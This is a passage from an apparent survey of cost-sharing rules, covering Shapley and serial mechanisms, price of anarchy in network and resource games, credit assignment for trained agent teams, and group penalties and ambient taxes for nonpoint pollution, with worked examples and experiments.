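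The VCG mechanism would serve all three, but it would collect 0.18 from the first agent and nothing from the others, leaving a deficit of 0.82. The two figures are close, but a deficit moves money from an outsider to the agents, while an unused service benefits nobody. Moulin and Shenker compare the worst cases. By their formulas, the largest VCG deficit for this kind of service is 1 for any number of agents. The largest loss of surplus under the Shapley mechanism (Moulin's mechanism with Shapley shares) is about 0.83 for three agents, 1.08 for four and 1.93 for ten. Moulin and Shenker still favour balanced mechanisms, because these resist manipulation by groups and let the designer choose among many ways of dividing the cost.

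The pattern behind these numbers is the harmonic number *H*ₖ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*k*. Let *S*\* be the efficient group, *k* its size and *C*(*S*\*) the cost of serving it. Roughgarden and Sundararajan show that, if newcomers add no more cost to larger groups,

surplus lost by the Shapley mechanism ≤ (*H*ₖ − 1) · *C*(*S*\*).

In the worst case, the mechanism drops everyone in *S*\*. Each of these agents values the service at less than the share it refused, and those shares add up to at most *H*ₖ times *C*(*S*\*). Serving nobody saves *C*(*S*\*), which accounts for the −1 in the bound. The bound grows slowly with the number of agents. *H*ₖ is 2.93 for ten agents, 5.19 for a hundred and 7.49 for a thousand.

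This bound limits the loss relative to the cost, so it guarantees little when the surplus is small. In the example, all of the surplus is lost. Roughgarden and Sundararajan cite a proof that no truthful mechanism can guarantee any positive fraction of the surplus if it covers the cost and charges at most a fixed multiple of it. But such examples arise only when the agents' values barely justify the cost. If the surplus available to three agents is at least five times the cost, the Shapley mechanism loses at most a sixth of that surplus.

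### When the Shapley mechanism is the best available

Other balanced formulas can do much worse. Suppose the agents have a fixed order of priority, and the first agent remaining pays the whole cost while the rest use the service free. If the service costs 1 and ten agents each value it at just under 1, they refuse one after another until nobody is served, and a surplus of almost 9 is lost. Moulin and Shenker prove that the Shapley mechanism has the smallest worst-case loss of all balanced Moulin mechanisms for every cost function in which a newcomer adds no more to the cost of a larger group than to that of a smaller one. They arrive at the Shapley value from incentives and efficiency, without assuming anything about fairness.

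*Is Shapley cost sharing optimal?* (Dobzinski, Mehta and colleagues, 2018) shows that when the service costs the same for any number of users, no truthful, balanced mechanism that uses no randomness and treats equal agents equally can do better than Moulin's family, even if it gives up resistance to groups. Letting mechanisms collect more than the cost would not help much either. Dobzinski and Ovadia point out that for every truthful mechanism that always covers its cost, the worst-case loss still grows at least logarithmically with the number of agents, as the harmonic number does.

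A subsidy helps somewhat more. Roughgarden and Sundararajan measure inefficiency by social cost, which is the cost of the service plus the value it would have had for those left out. With 1,000 agents, the Shapley mechanism guarantees a social cost of at most 7.49 times the minimum. If agents pay only 37 per cent of their Shapley shares and an outsider pays the rest, their formula gives a limit of 4.47 times the minimum. Subsidies cannot remove the inefficiency altogether, because low prices also attract agents for whom the service isn't worth its cost.

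The results are weaker for other kinds of cost. When agents share the cost of the cheapest network connecting them to a source, a newcomer can add more cost to a larger group than to a smaller one. Roughgarden and Sundararajan show that the worst-case loss of the best Moulin mechanism then grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of agents, and such mechanisms may have to charge up to twice the cost. VCG can also require less communication. For transmissions over a network tree, Feigenbaum, Papadimitriou and Shenker show that two messages per link are enough to compute VCG payments, and they give evidence that the total number of messages grows quadratically under the Shapley mechanism.

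Moulin mechanisms also work only if they can withhold the service from anyone who refuses to pay. That is possible with a drain connection but not with a flood barrier, which protects everyone behind it. *On the optimality of Shapley mechanism for funding public excludable goods* (2023) shows how much this matters. Suppose a barrier costs 1, *n* agents each value it at just under 1, and a truthful mechanism that covers the cost builds it. At least one agent then pays 1/*n* or more. If that agent's value were just under 1/*n*, it would refuse to pay, and the mechanism could not build the barrier because it cannot exclude that agent. The agents would forgo a total value of almost *n* − 1 + 1/*n* to save a cost of 1. For a hundred agents the forgone value is about 99, whereas with exclusion it is never more than 5.19 under the Shapley mechanism.

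## Which sharing rules lead agents to use common resources well?

The mechanisms in the previous section collect reports and decide who gets the service. With many common resources, agents make that decision themselves. Farms pump as much groundwater as they like and network users choose their own routes, so a designer can only set how they share the resulting cost. The designer can often observe what each agent uses, which is much more informative than knowing only the total.

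Two ratios measure how well a rule works. The price of anarchy is the total cost of the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost, and the price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium. The price of anarchy matters most when agents find their own way to an equilibrium. If somebody can propose an equilibrium to them, the price of stability is more informative, because no agent gains by being the only one to deviate from it. When agents choose how much to use, a low total cost may only mean that they use too little, so the ratios are based on surplus instead, which is the total value of the use minus its cost.

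### Paying the average cost

Suppose three farms pump from one aquifer. Pumping lowers the water level and makes every unit more expensive to lift, so pumping *Q* units in total costs *Q*²/2. Each unit is worth 12 to any farm. The surplus, 12*Q* − *Q*²/2, is greatest at *Q* = 12, where one more unit would cost as much as it is worth. The surplus is then 72, or 24 per farm if each pumps 4.

Under average-cost sharing, agents pay in proportion to their use, so a farm that pumps *q*ᵢ pays *q*ᵢ*Q*/2. This rule may arise without anyone designing it. Mosk-Aoyama and Roughgarden point out in *Worst-Case Efficiency Analysis of Queueing Disciplines* that a first-come, first-served queue divides delay among its users in the same way.

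Pumping slightly more costs a farm (*Q* + *q*ᵢ)/2 per extra unit. It expands until this equals 12, so *q*ᵢ = 24 − *Q*. Adding this up over the three farms gives *Q* = 72 − 3*Q*, or *Q* = 18. Each farm pumps 6 and is left with 18 instead of 24. With *n* agents who value a unit at *b*, the same steps give *q*ᵢ = 2*b* − *Q* and therefore

*Q* = 2*bn*/(*n* + 1), compared with the efficient *Q* = *b*.

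The farms overuse the aquifer because each bears only part of the cost it adds. When all three pump 4 units, another unit raises the total cost by 12, but the farm that pumps it pays only 8 and the other two pay 2 each. A group of *n* agents obtains 4*n*/(*n* + 1)² of the possible surplus, which is 75 per cent for three agents and 4 per cent for a hundred.

### The serial rule

Moulin and Shenker (1992), in *Serial Cost Sharing*, propose a balanced rule that protects small users from large ones. For three agents with demands *q*₁ ≤ *q*₂ ≤ *q*₃ and a cost function *C*, it works as follows:

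1. The smallest user pays a third of what it would cost if everyone used *q*₁, which is *C*(3*q*₁)/3.
2. The next pays the same amount, plus half the cost added if both larger users went up to *q*₂. That addition is *C*(*q*₁ + 2*q*₂) − *C*(3*q*₁).
3. The largest pays as much as the second, plus all of the remaining cost.

If the farms pump 2, 4 and 6, they pay 6, 22 and 44 under the serial rule and 12, 24 and 36 under average-cost sharing. If the largest farm then pumps 8 instead of 6, the total cost rises from 72 to 98. The largest farm pays all of that increase under the serial rule, but under average-cost sharing the other two pay 6 of it between them.

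An agent pays for another unit at the marginal cost of the total that would result if nobody used more than it does. In the aquifer, the marginal cost at a total of *s* is *s*. A farm that pumps less than 4 therefore pays at most three times its own use for another unit, which is less than 12, so it should pump more whatever the others do. Once every farm pumps at least 4, a farm that pumps more than 4 pays over 12 for its last unit, so it should pump less. Each farm therefore pumps 4. For *n* agents, the same reasoning gives *b*/*n* each and a total of *b*, the efficient amount.

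Moulin and Shenker prove that if returns are decreasing and preferences are convex and monotonic, this kind of elimination leads to a single equilibrium, from which no group can gain by deviating together. No other smooth rule gives a unique equilibrium for all such preferences.

### When users differ

The serial rule is efficient in the aquifer only because the farms are identical. Suppose there are two farms, and a unit of water is worth 6 to the first and 12 to the second. The surplus is largest, at 72, when the second farm gets all the water. Under the serial rule, the first pumps 3 and the second 9. The total of 12 is efficient, but the first farm uses water that is worth more to the second, so the surplus is only 54. Average-cost sharing happens to be efficient here, because the second farm pumps 12 and makes water too expensive for the first. But the first farm then gains nothing,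 compared with 9 under the serial rule.

For quadratic costs, Mosk-Aoyama and Roughgarden calculate the worst case over all possible values. The table gives the share of the possible surplus that the agents obtain.

| Agents | Average cost, identical agents | Average cost, worst case | Serial rule, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89% | 80% | 75% |
| 3 | 75% | 67% | 65% |
| 4 | 64% | 57% | 60% |
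| 10 | 33% | 31% | 47% |
| 40 | 10% | 9% | 35% |

With four or more agents, the serial rule has the better guarantee, and its advantage grows as the number of agents rises. Charging part of the cost by each rule can do slightly better than using either alone, but for ten agents the best mixture guarantees only 48 per cent.

*The Worst-Case Efficiency of Cost Sharing Methods in Resource Allocation Games* (Harks and Miller, 2011) extends the average-cost results from a single resource to networks of resources. The guarantee is 4/(*n* + 3) when the average cost is a convex function of use, as it is here, and at least 1/*n* for any convex total cost. The paper also shows that average-cost sharing is the only balanced rule that charges everyone the same price per unit. A single price is useful in a large network because each resource then needs only one number, but the only balanced rule that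 provides it has these weak guarantees.

### Sharing links in a network

Agents may also have to choose which resources to use. In *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues (2004) study agents who each need a connection through a network. Each agent picks a path, and the users of each link split its cost equally. These equal shares are also the Shapley shares, because a link costs the same however many agents use it.

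Suppose three agents can build private links for 1, 1/2 and 1/3, or split the cost of a shared link, 1.01, equally. Sharing has the lowest total cost, and each agent would pay 0.337. But the third agent can save a little by building its own link for 0.333. The other two would then pay 0.505 each, so the second leaves and pays 0.50. The first would have to pay 1.01 alone, so it leaves too and pays 1. The total is now 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 11/6, or 1.83. This is the only equilibrium, because any group of *k* agents on the shared link includes one whose private link costs at most 1/*k*, which is less than its share of 1.01/*k*. Agents left the Shapley mechanism of the previous section one after another in the same way.

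As the cost of the shared link approaches 1, the price of stability approaches 11/6, the harmonic number *H*₃. Anshelevich and colleagues prove that this is the worst possible case. With *k* agents, some equilibrium always costs at most *H*ₖ times the minimum. The proof uses a potential function, a single number that changes with every move by exactly as much as the moving agent's own cost. If *x*ₑ agents use link *e*, which costs *c*ₑ, the potential is

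Φ = Σ *c*ₑ (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*x*ₑ),

where the sum runs over all links in use. An agent that becomes the *x*th user of a link pays *c*ₑ/*x*, which is also what it adds to Φ. When it leaves, it takes the same amount away. In the example, Φ starts at 1.852 with everyone on the shared link and falls to 1.848, 1.843 and 1.833 as the three agents leave, each time by the amount the agent saves.

Since every move that benefits the mover lowers Φ, and the agents have only finitely many combinations of paths, such moves must eventually end, and they can end only in an equilibrium. The potential is also never less than the total cost, because the first term for each link is its full cost, and never more than *H*ₖ times the total cost. Starting from the cheapest network, agents therefore reach an equilibrium with

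total cost ≤ Φ at the equilibrium ≤ Φ at the start ≤ *H*ₖ × minimum cost.

In a congestion game, the cost of a resource to each user depends only on how many agents use it. All congestion games have such a potential, but this doesn't guarantee that agents reach an equilibrium quickly. Anshelevich and colleagues construct networks in which the number of moves grows exponentially with the number of agents, and they show that finding a low-cost equilibrium is computationally hard in general.

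Agents can also get stuck in a bad equilibrium. Suppose three agents can use either of two parallel links, which cost 1 and 3. If all three use the expensive link, each pays 1, and moving alone to the cheap one would also cost 1, so nobody gains by moving. The price of anarchy is 3 here, and with *k* agents it can be *k*. The price of stability is 1, so recommending the cheap link to all three agents would be enough to get them to the best outcome.

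A designer who knows that a cheaper link exists can also use a different rule to move agents off the expensive one. The rule charges the whole cost of 3 to one user, who will then leave, and does the same to the next. Rules that set the shares for each resource without regard to the others cannot do this. *Resource-Aware Cost-Sharing Mechanisms with Priors* cites a proof that the price of anarchy under such "oblivious" rules can grow in proportion to the number of agents, even when costs are concave.

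### Which rules guarantee an equilibrium

An equal split guarantees an equilibrium in these networks because the cost of a link doesn't depend on who uses it. Suppose instead that a large and a small aircraft can each choose between two identical airfields. The large one needs a long runway, which costs 4 and can serve both. The small one needs only a short runway, which costs 1. If they split the cost equally, each pays 2 when they share an airfield. The large aircraft pays less by sharing, but the small one pays less alone. One of them can therefore always pay less by moving, so no equilibrium exists unless they choose at random. Under the Shapley value, the large aircraft would pay 3.50 and the small one 0.50 when sharing. Each would pay less than it would alone, so both would stay.

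Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman (2014) generalise this example in *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria*. They prove that, for any fixed function giving a resource's cost from the set of its users, a balanced rule guarantees an equilibrium in every game, whatever resources and options the agents have, if and only if it is a generalised weighted Shapley value.

For each group of agents, the Shapley value equally splits the part of the cost that arises only when the whole group is present. A weighted Shapley value splits that part in proportion to fixed weights, and a generalised one can also rank agents in classes, so that only the highest-ranking members of the group pay. Games that use any of these rules have a potential function or a close relative of one. A designer who wants to guarantee an equilibrium must use potential games, although many other games also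 have equilibria.

The theorem excludes some natural rules, such as splitting the cost of a link in proportion to each user's traffic. Suppose three agents with traffic of 1, 2 and 4 can share a link that costs 1 or build private links for 0.50 each. The heaviest user would pay 4/7 of the shared link, or 0.57, so it leaves. The next would then pay 2/3, so it leaves too. The last would have to pay the full cost, so it also builds a private link. Anshelevich and colleagues use this pattern to show that, with *k* agents, the best equilibrium can cost *k*/2 times the minimum. For ten agents that is 5, compared with at most 2.93 under an equal split.

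Requiring the guarantee to hold in every game is demanding, and other rules may also work if the designer knows the agents' options. A guaranteed equilibrium may still be a poor one. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues cite a case in which a balanced weighted Shapley rule, whatever its weights, can leave even the best equilibrium with only half the possible benefit.

### Charging agents what they add

If balance is unnecessary, the designer can charge each agent its marginal contribution, which is the total cost with the agent minus the total cost without it. When an agent changes its action, its own cost then changes by exactly as much as the total. The total cost is therefore the potential function, so the cooperative outcome is always an equilibrium and the price of stability is 1. Computing each share also takes only two evaluations of the cost, whereas computing the Shapley value may take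 exponentially many.

In the network with private links, nobody on the shared link pays and nobody leaves, but an outsider has to pay the whole 1.01, as with VCG payments for a service with a fixed cost. The rule also leaves bad equilibria in place. If all three agents are on the link that costs 3 rather than the one that costs 1, each pays nothing, while an agent who moved alone would pay 1.

The aquifer has the opposite imbalance, since payments exceed the cost. If three farms pump 4 each, the cost is 72. If any one of them stopped pumping, the cost would be 32, so each pays 40 and the payments total 120. Harks and Miller call this rule incremental cost sharing and prove that every equilibrium under it is efficient when agents choose quantities and costs are convex.

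With quadratic costs, the designer can return the excess without changing the farms' incentives. Each of the three farms gets a rebate equal to the product of the other two farms' use, here 4 × 4 = 16. The rebates total 48, which equals the excess, and they equal the excess whatever quantities the farms pump. No farm can influence its own rebate, so pumping 12 in total remains an equilibrium. The impossibility result of the previous section does not apply, because each farm's choice only has to be best given what the others actually pump. However, if one farm pumps nothing and the other two pump 6 each, the first receives 36, so some shares can be negative, and outsiders might join just to collect rebates. Mosk-Aoyama and Roughgarden report that Moulin proved that for every quadratic cost function, some balanced rule with negative shares makes selfish use fully efficient.

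Marginal-cost pricing, a simpler compromise, charges everyone the marginal cost *Q* for each unit. Each of the three farms then pumps 3, which gives a surplus of 67.50 out of 72. Harks and Miller show that, with quadratic costs, this rule guarantees two thirds of the surplus for any number of agents, whereas the guarantees of the serial and average-cost rules fall towards zero as the number grows. But the farms pay 81 for pumping that costs 40.50, and the surplus figure does not count the excess as a loss. If an outsider keeps the excess, the farms together have 27 left, half of what they would have under average-cost sharing.

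### Sharing the cost of joint orders

A designer who knows more about the agents can sometimes do well with a balanced rule. *Achieving Coordination in Non-Cooperative Joint Replenishment Games* (Luo and Wang, 2025) studies retailers who order from the same warehouse. The retailers included in a delivery share its fixed cost. Each retailer chooses how often to order, and ordering less often raises its storage costs.

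Suppose a delivery costs 18, and two retailers that order every *T* weeks have weekly storage costs of 17*T* and *T*. The cheapest plan is a joint delivery every week, which costs 18 + 18 = 36 a week in total. Under an equal split, the second retailer would pay 9 for delivery and 1 for storage, or 10 a week. It can reduce this to 2.25 + 4 = 6.25 by ordering every four weeks. The first retailer still orders weekly, so the number of deliveries stays the same, but the total cost rises to 39 because the second retailer stores more. If the retailers split the delivery cost in proportion to their storage costs, 17 to 1, the second pays 1 per delivery and has no reason to order less often.

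Luo and Wang prove that under this second rule the price of stability is at most 1.25 for any number of retailers, even if each also has its own ordering costs. Under an equal split, the known bound grows with the square root of ln *n*. Their model allows only intervals that double from one to the next, such as one, two or four weeks. In this setting, any fixed weights lead to one equilibrium that every retailer prefers to the rest, so the price of stability is a sensible measure.

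The weights depend on storage costs, which retailers may keep private. A designer can instead base the weights on demand, which is visible from the size and timing of orders. The price of stability then depends on how much per-item storage costs differ between retailers, and no other choice of weights can give a fundamentally better guarantee without information on those costs. Another rule achieves a price of stability of exactly 1, but it requires knowing every retailer's costs and lets some retailers pay nothing towards joint deliveries.

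### Training rewards for artificial agents

Developers who train teams of artificial agents face the same choice of rules. In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts its behaviour to increase a numerical reward, so developers must turn a team's success into a reward for each member. The simplest method gives every member the team's result as its reward. This creates the right incentives, as does making each agent liable for the whole loss.

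An agent rewarded for the team's performance can hardly tell what effect it has had. If the contributions of 100 agents add up and vary independently by similar amounts, each agent accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variance in the team reward, and the rest is noise from the other 99. A shared reward can also require a lot of communication. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) gives the example of a large network in which every router would need to know the throughput of the whole network at every step.

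In the late 1990s, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed a reward that removes much of this noise. Their "wonderful life utility", described in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, is the team's result minus what it would have been without the agent. It is the best-known difference reward, a type of reward that subtracts from the team's result something the agent cannot influence. This leaves the agent's incentives unchanged, just as fees that depend only on other agents' reports do in a truthful mechanism. If the agents' contributions simply add up, the subtraction removes all the noise from the other agents. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* explains that the reward can also be easier to learn from in more complex cases, because it depends more on the agent's own action and less on everyone else's.

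*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) points out that this is the marginal-contribution rule again. The rule's main drawback is that it can run a deficit, but this doesn't matter in training, because rewards are only numbers in a program and nobody has to finance them.

Rewarding each agent by how much the team's result would change without it can give misleading credit. If two agents both find the answer to a question, removing either one changes nothing, so both get a reward of zero. Shapley credit would give each a half. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) proposes Shapley credit for teams of language models, with negative credit for agents that make the team worse. But the exact calculation needs the team's result for every subset of agents, and there are 1,024 subsets for ten agents and over a million for twenty. *Reinforcement Learning for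 LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, considers even approximations by sampling impractical for large industrial teams. It also notes that one training method based on a shared team reward does not directly address free-riding.

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) tests individual credit experimentally. A planner divides a question into subtasks, and workers use tools such as web search to solve them. Each worker's reward combines the team's result, a reward for valid tool use and an individual credit. The individual credit is the team's score minus its score when that worker's contribution is masked, where a correct answer scores 1 and any other outcome scores 0. This credit is a difference reward, despite the "Shapley" in the method's name, because it measures only the effect of removing the worker from the full team. The planner's credit is based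 on the average of its workers' positive credits.

The trained team averaged 32.56 across four sets of questions, compared with 30.81 for a team that used the same underlying model, Qwen3-8B, and a method based on a shared reward. The gain was largest on MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps of reasoning. The score there rose from 47.00 to 50.76, while the gain on FRAMES was only 0.19 points. Individual credit may not explain the whole difference, because the new method also rewarded valid tool use. The planner and the workers were copies of a single model with different instructions, and training updated that one model. The credit therefore helped the model learn which behaviour was useful in each role, but the experiment did not test whether individual credit would lead agents with separate interests to cooperate.

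## What can a rule do when only the joint loss is observed?

Most of the rules for common resources rely on a record of what each agent uses. But when several farms drain into one river, a regulator may know only how polluted the river is. In that case, Holmstrom's 1982 theorem rules out any balanced solution for agents who can vary their care smoothly.

### Why balanced shares fall short

Suppose each extra unit of care costs an agent more than the last, and the joint loss *L* falls smoothly as care increases. In the cooperative outcome, the last bit of care an agent takes costs as much as it saves the whole group. A self-interested agent stops when the last bit costs as much as it saves that agent. The two points coincide only if the agent's share *s*ᵢ(*L*) rises by the full amount of any increase in the loss, so that

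*s*ᵢ′(*L*) = 1 for every agent *i*.

The slopes of the *n* shares then add up to *n*. But the shares under a balanced rule add up to *L*, so their slopes must add up to 1, and both can hold only if there is a single agent.

Border points out that this argument covers only shares that change smoothly with the loss, and a rule might do better by making them jump. His full proof therefore considers small lapses in care. Any agent could cut its care just enough to raise the loss by a small amount ε, and the designer cannot tell which one did. The rule must therefore raise every agent's share by at least what that agent would have saved. Near the cooperative outcome each would have saved almost ε, so the shares have to rise by almost *n*ε in total, but a balanced rule can raise them by only ε.

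For example, let *a* units of care cost an agent *a*²/2, and let each unit lower the joint loss by 6. The cooperative outcome is for every agent to take 6 units. An agent that cuts back to 5.9 saves 0.595 and adds 0.6 to the loss. To deter three agents from cutting back, the rule must raise their combined share of the loss by 3 × 0.595 = 1.785. Deterring two takes 1.19, but the loss rises by only 0.6.

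In the building, each agent either takes care or doesn't. To deter one lapse when all three agents take care, a rule must raise each agent's payment by at least 4, or 12 in all, but the lapse adds only 9 to the loss. A group fine of 3 on top of the loss covers the difference. With two agents, the payments need to rise by only 8, so an equal split is enough. The smooth case has no such exceptions, because the smallest lapses save an agent almost as much as they add to the loss.

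### Fining the whole group

The effect of a fine depends on whether it grows with the loss. Suppose the three agents equally split the loss and a flat fine of 3, which is charged whenever there is any loss. If the other two take care, an agent pays 4 whether it takes care or not, so a slightly larger fine gives it a reason to take care. But if the other two are careless, taking care costs it 4 + 21/3 = 11 and carelessness costs 30/3 = 10. Universal carelessness is therefore also an equilibrium, and it leaves each agent worse off than it would be without the fine. If the fine is instead slightly more than 3 for every 9 of loss, a lapse always costs an agent more than 4, so care is dominant.

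Border describes a flat penalty for teams in general. Each member receives a fixed sum, larger than its cost of effort, if output reaches the efficient level, and nothing otherwise. A member that shirks loses the whole sum, so full effort is an equilibrium. There are other equilibria, because nobody has a reason to work if the others have put the target out of reach.

The members also have to keep to the contract after a failure. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) explains that once output has fallen short, they would all prefer to abandon the contract and share what they have produced. Holmstrom's answer is a budget breaker, an outsider who receives the forfeited output and so has a reason to insist on the penalty. Rasmusen objects that this outsider also has a reason to want the team to fail.

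In the building example, the collector has a strong incentive to bribe an agent to lapse. If each agent is liable for the whole loss, one lapse leaves the collector with a surplus of 18. The agent that lapses pays 9 and saves 4, so a bribe of slightly more than 5 would persuade it, and the collector would keep almost 13. Smaller fines reduce this incentive, but using a collector with no influence over the agents is safer.

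Another team can fill this role. *A New Solution for the Moral Hazard Problem in Team Production* proposes that the team that contributes less pay the team that contributes more, in proportion to the difference. Suppose there is an identical building next door, and the building with the larger loss pays the other slightly more than a third of the difference. When one agent lapses, its building bears the loss of 9 and pays the other slightly more than 3, so each of its three agents pays just over 4. Taking care is again a dominant strategy, and the six agents' payments add up to the two buildings' losses.

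This is consistent with Holmstrom's theorem, because the designer observes two losses instead of one. In the accompanying experiment, contributions came close to the optimum when the transfer was large enough. The method works only if the teams are comparable and cannot sabotage each other, which they would have reason to do because each gains from the other's failures.

### Charging everyone for the total

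In environmental regulation, the state is an obvious outsider to collect the money. Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, an early version of an article that she published in 1988, applies Holmstrom's idea to pollution from many sources that a regulator cannot measure separately. The regulator measures the total pollution *x* in a river and sets a target *x̄*. Each suspected polluter then pays

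*T*(*x*) = *t*(*x* − *x̄*), plus a fixed penalty *k* if *x* exceeds *x̄*.

Below the target, the first term is negative and the polluter receives a subsidy. Either part can provide the right incentive alone:

- With only the proportional charge, *t* times the pollution that another unit of abatement is expected to prevent must equal the cost of that unit at the efficient level. If each unit of pollution does the same damage, *t* equals that damage, so every polluter pays for all of it.
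- With only the penalty, *k* times the resulting increase in the probability of meeting the target must equal the cost of the unit.

Farms can still choose the cheapest way to reduce pollution, and the regulator only has to monitor the river. But to set *t* and *k* correctly, the regulator must estimate abatement costs, the damage, and each farm's effect on the river. Segerson thinks regulators would need a model of each watershed to do this.

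Weather also affects pollution, so a careful farm can be penalised for bad luck. Suppose care costs a farm 4 a year, and the river meets its target in 80 per cent of years if every farm takes care but in 60 per cent if one does not. To make care worthwhile, the penalty must be at least 4/0.2 = 20 for each farm. Careful farms still pay it in one year out of five, which adds an average of 4 a year to their costs. A proportional charge avoids this average cost if the regulator sets the target at the pollution expected when everyone takes care, because farms then receive as much in dry years as they pay in wet ones, on average.

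Limited liability makes fixed penalties less effective. If a farm can pay at most 15, a lapse raises its expected penalty by only 0.2 × 15 = 3, which is less than the cost of care. In a large group, one farm's lapse might lower the probability of meeting the target by 2 percentage points instead of 20, which would raise the necessary penalty to 200. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, similarly find that small teams can write more efficient contracts than large ones when only joint output is observable.

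The proportional charge can also be expensive for the state. When pollution falls below the target, every farm receives credit for the entire reduction, so the subsidies may far exceed the benefit. Segerson suggests lowering *t* and raising *k* to compensate, which preserves the incentive but brings back more of the fixed penalty's problems.

### Penalties that fall on a random member

A rule can fine some agents and stay balanced by giving the fines to others. Holmstrom's theorem assumes that agents care only about their average payment, but Rasmusen shows that a balanced rule can work if agents dislike risk.

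He compares two kinds of lottery. Under a "scapegoat" rule, one randomly chosen agent pays as much as it can, and the others share whatever this raises beyond the loss. Under a "massacre" rule, all but one pay as much as they can, and the remaining agent receives the excess. The table applies both rules to a single lapse in the building, assuming that no agent can pay more than 9 and that agents value an uncertain payment at its mean plus a thirtieth of its variance.

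| Rule | The three payments | Mean | Variance | Equivalent certain payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 0 | 3.00 |
| Scapegoat | 9, 0, 0 | 3 | 18 | 3.60 |
| Massacre | 9, 9, −9 | 3 | 72 | 5.40 |

A lapse saves an agent 4, so only the massacre rule deters it. The scapegoat rule would also deter it if agents could pay at least 10.75, whereas the massacre rule requires them to be able to pay only about 6.87. Rasmusen proves that, for identical agents, the massacre rule achieves the cooperative outcome whenever any balanced rule can, because no other rule exposes a lapsing agent to as much risk.

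Random penalties need no manager who profits from failure, but they have an enforcement problem because, after a failure and before the draw, all the agents would prefer to cancel the lottery. Rasmusen suggests holding the draw before anyone sees the output. An agent that expects everyone to have done their part has no reason to object, and once the agents know who would pay, the winners will block any change.

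In his model, output depends only on effort, so the lottery never takes effect if everyone does what they should. If output also depended on luck, careful agents would sometimes have to take part in the lottery, and the risk aversion that makes it a deterrent would also make it harmful to them.

A dispute about pollution policy centred on risk aversion. In 1991 Anastasios Xepapadeas proposed fining one randomly chosen polluter and giving the money to the others. He assumed that polluters are risk-neutral. Alpízar, Requate and Schram (2004), in *Collective versus Random Fining*, recount that critics noticed a conflict with Holmstrom's theorem. Kritikos showed that random fines work for risk-neutral polluters if the others do not receive the money, while Herriges and colleagues argued that fines passed on to the others work if polluters are risk-averse.

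### What happens in the laboratory

In *Exogenous Targeting Instruments Under Differing Information Conditions*, Spraggon (2007) tested Segerson's proportional charge on groups of six participants. Each participant chose a number *x*, representing emissions, up to a maximum *m*, and earned 25 − 0.002(*m* − *x*)². Each also lost 0.3 for every unit by which the group total exceeded 150, or gained 0.3 for every unit by which it fell short. Without the charge, everyone would choose their maximum, for a total of 600. With it, each participant's best choice is *m* − 75 whatever the others do, which brings the total to 150.

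In some groups, all six participants had a maximum of 100. In others, three had a maximum of 125 and three had 75, so their best choices were 50 and 0 respectively. Spraggon also varied what participants knew. The table gives the average group totals, each from three sessions.

| What participants knew | Identical participants | Unequal participants |
|---|---|---|
| Group size and everyone's payoffs | 158 | 170 |
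| Group size and their own payoffs | 175 | 175 |
| Only their own payoffs | 151 | 197 |

The charge removed most of the excess, even where participants knew nothing about one another. Differences between the cells are hard to interpret because there were so few sessions and those with full information took place at another university. Unequal groups tended to exceed the target partly because participants whose best choice was 0 could only err upwards.

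A group's total can be near the target even when the wrong people have cut back. If all members of an unequal group chose 25, the total would be 150, but the group would achieve only 88.9 per cent of the possible improvement, because the larger polluters would cut too much and the smaller ones too little. *Exogenous Targeting Instruments with Heterogeneous Agents* also reports substantial inefficiency and inequality in groups that reached their target. In *Experiments on Damage-Based Ambient Taxes for Nonpoint Source Polluters*, Suter, Vossler and colleagues (2008) found emissions close to the optimum when participants could not communicate. Changing the threshold at which the tax began did not change average emissions but made individual choices less efficient.

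Collusion could push a group in the opposite direction. In Spraggon's design, six identical participants who follow their own interests earn 13.75 each. If all of them chose 0, each would earn 5 privately and receive a subsidy of 45. The regulator would pay out 270 for an additional reduction that prevents damage of 45 and costs the polluters 52.50 in private earnings. *Nonpoint Source Pollution and Cooperation* (Millock and Salanié, 2005) treats such cooperation as a separate objection to charges on total pollution. Dividing the charge by six would give a colluding group the right incentive, but the smaller charge would be far too weak for polluters who act separately, so the regulator has to know whether the group is colluding.

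Fixed fines have performed less well. Alpízar and his co-authors tested them on 16 pairs of managers of Costa Rican coffee mills and 37 pairs of students. Each participant chose to abate from 0 to 3 units of pollution. The first unit cost 20, the second 40 and the third 60. Each unit was worth 50 to society, so each participant should abate 2. The pair shared a subsidy of 50 per unit, minus a fine of 34 if they abated fewer than 4 units in total. In another version, one randomly chosen member paid the whole fine and the other received the whole subsidy.

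The equilibrium was the most common combination of choices, but it accounted for only 33 to 68 per cent of outcomes, depending on the round. The payoffs may explain this. If both members abate 2 units, each earns 74, and a member that switches to 1 still earns 72. But if the other member abates 1, a member earns only 32 by abating 2, compared with 47 by abating 1. Choosing 2 over 1 therefore raises expected earnings only if a member is at least 88 per cent sure that the other will choose 2. When managers missed the equilibrium, they tended to abate too much, whereas students tended to abate too little, which is a reason for caution about experiments that use only students. Alpízar and colleagues could not detect a difference between collective and random fines after allowing for the order of play.

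*Collective and Random Fining versus Tax/Subsidy* reports that neither kind of fine brought about the efficient equilibrium, and that participants abated even less with experience. A proportional charge with subsidies did better, though participants abated slightly too much. Cochard, Willinger and Xepapadeas (2005), in *Efficiency of nonpoint source pollution instruments*, found the opposite ranking. A tax on total pollution was very efficient and a group fine fairly efficient, but adding subsidies to the tax left participants worse off than no regulation. Their polluters also suffered from the pollution themselves, which gave them some reason to hold back even without regulation. Subsidies make joint over-abatement profitable, so a regulator who fears collusion has a further reason to prefer the tax alone.

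### Unequal rewards for identical agents

The coffee managers' game has a second equilibrium, in which both members abate only 1 unit. A designer may want to eliminate such equilibria. Winter (2004) shows in *Incentives and Discrimination* that the cheapest way to do this can be to reward identical agents differently.

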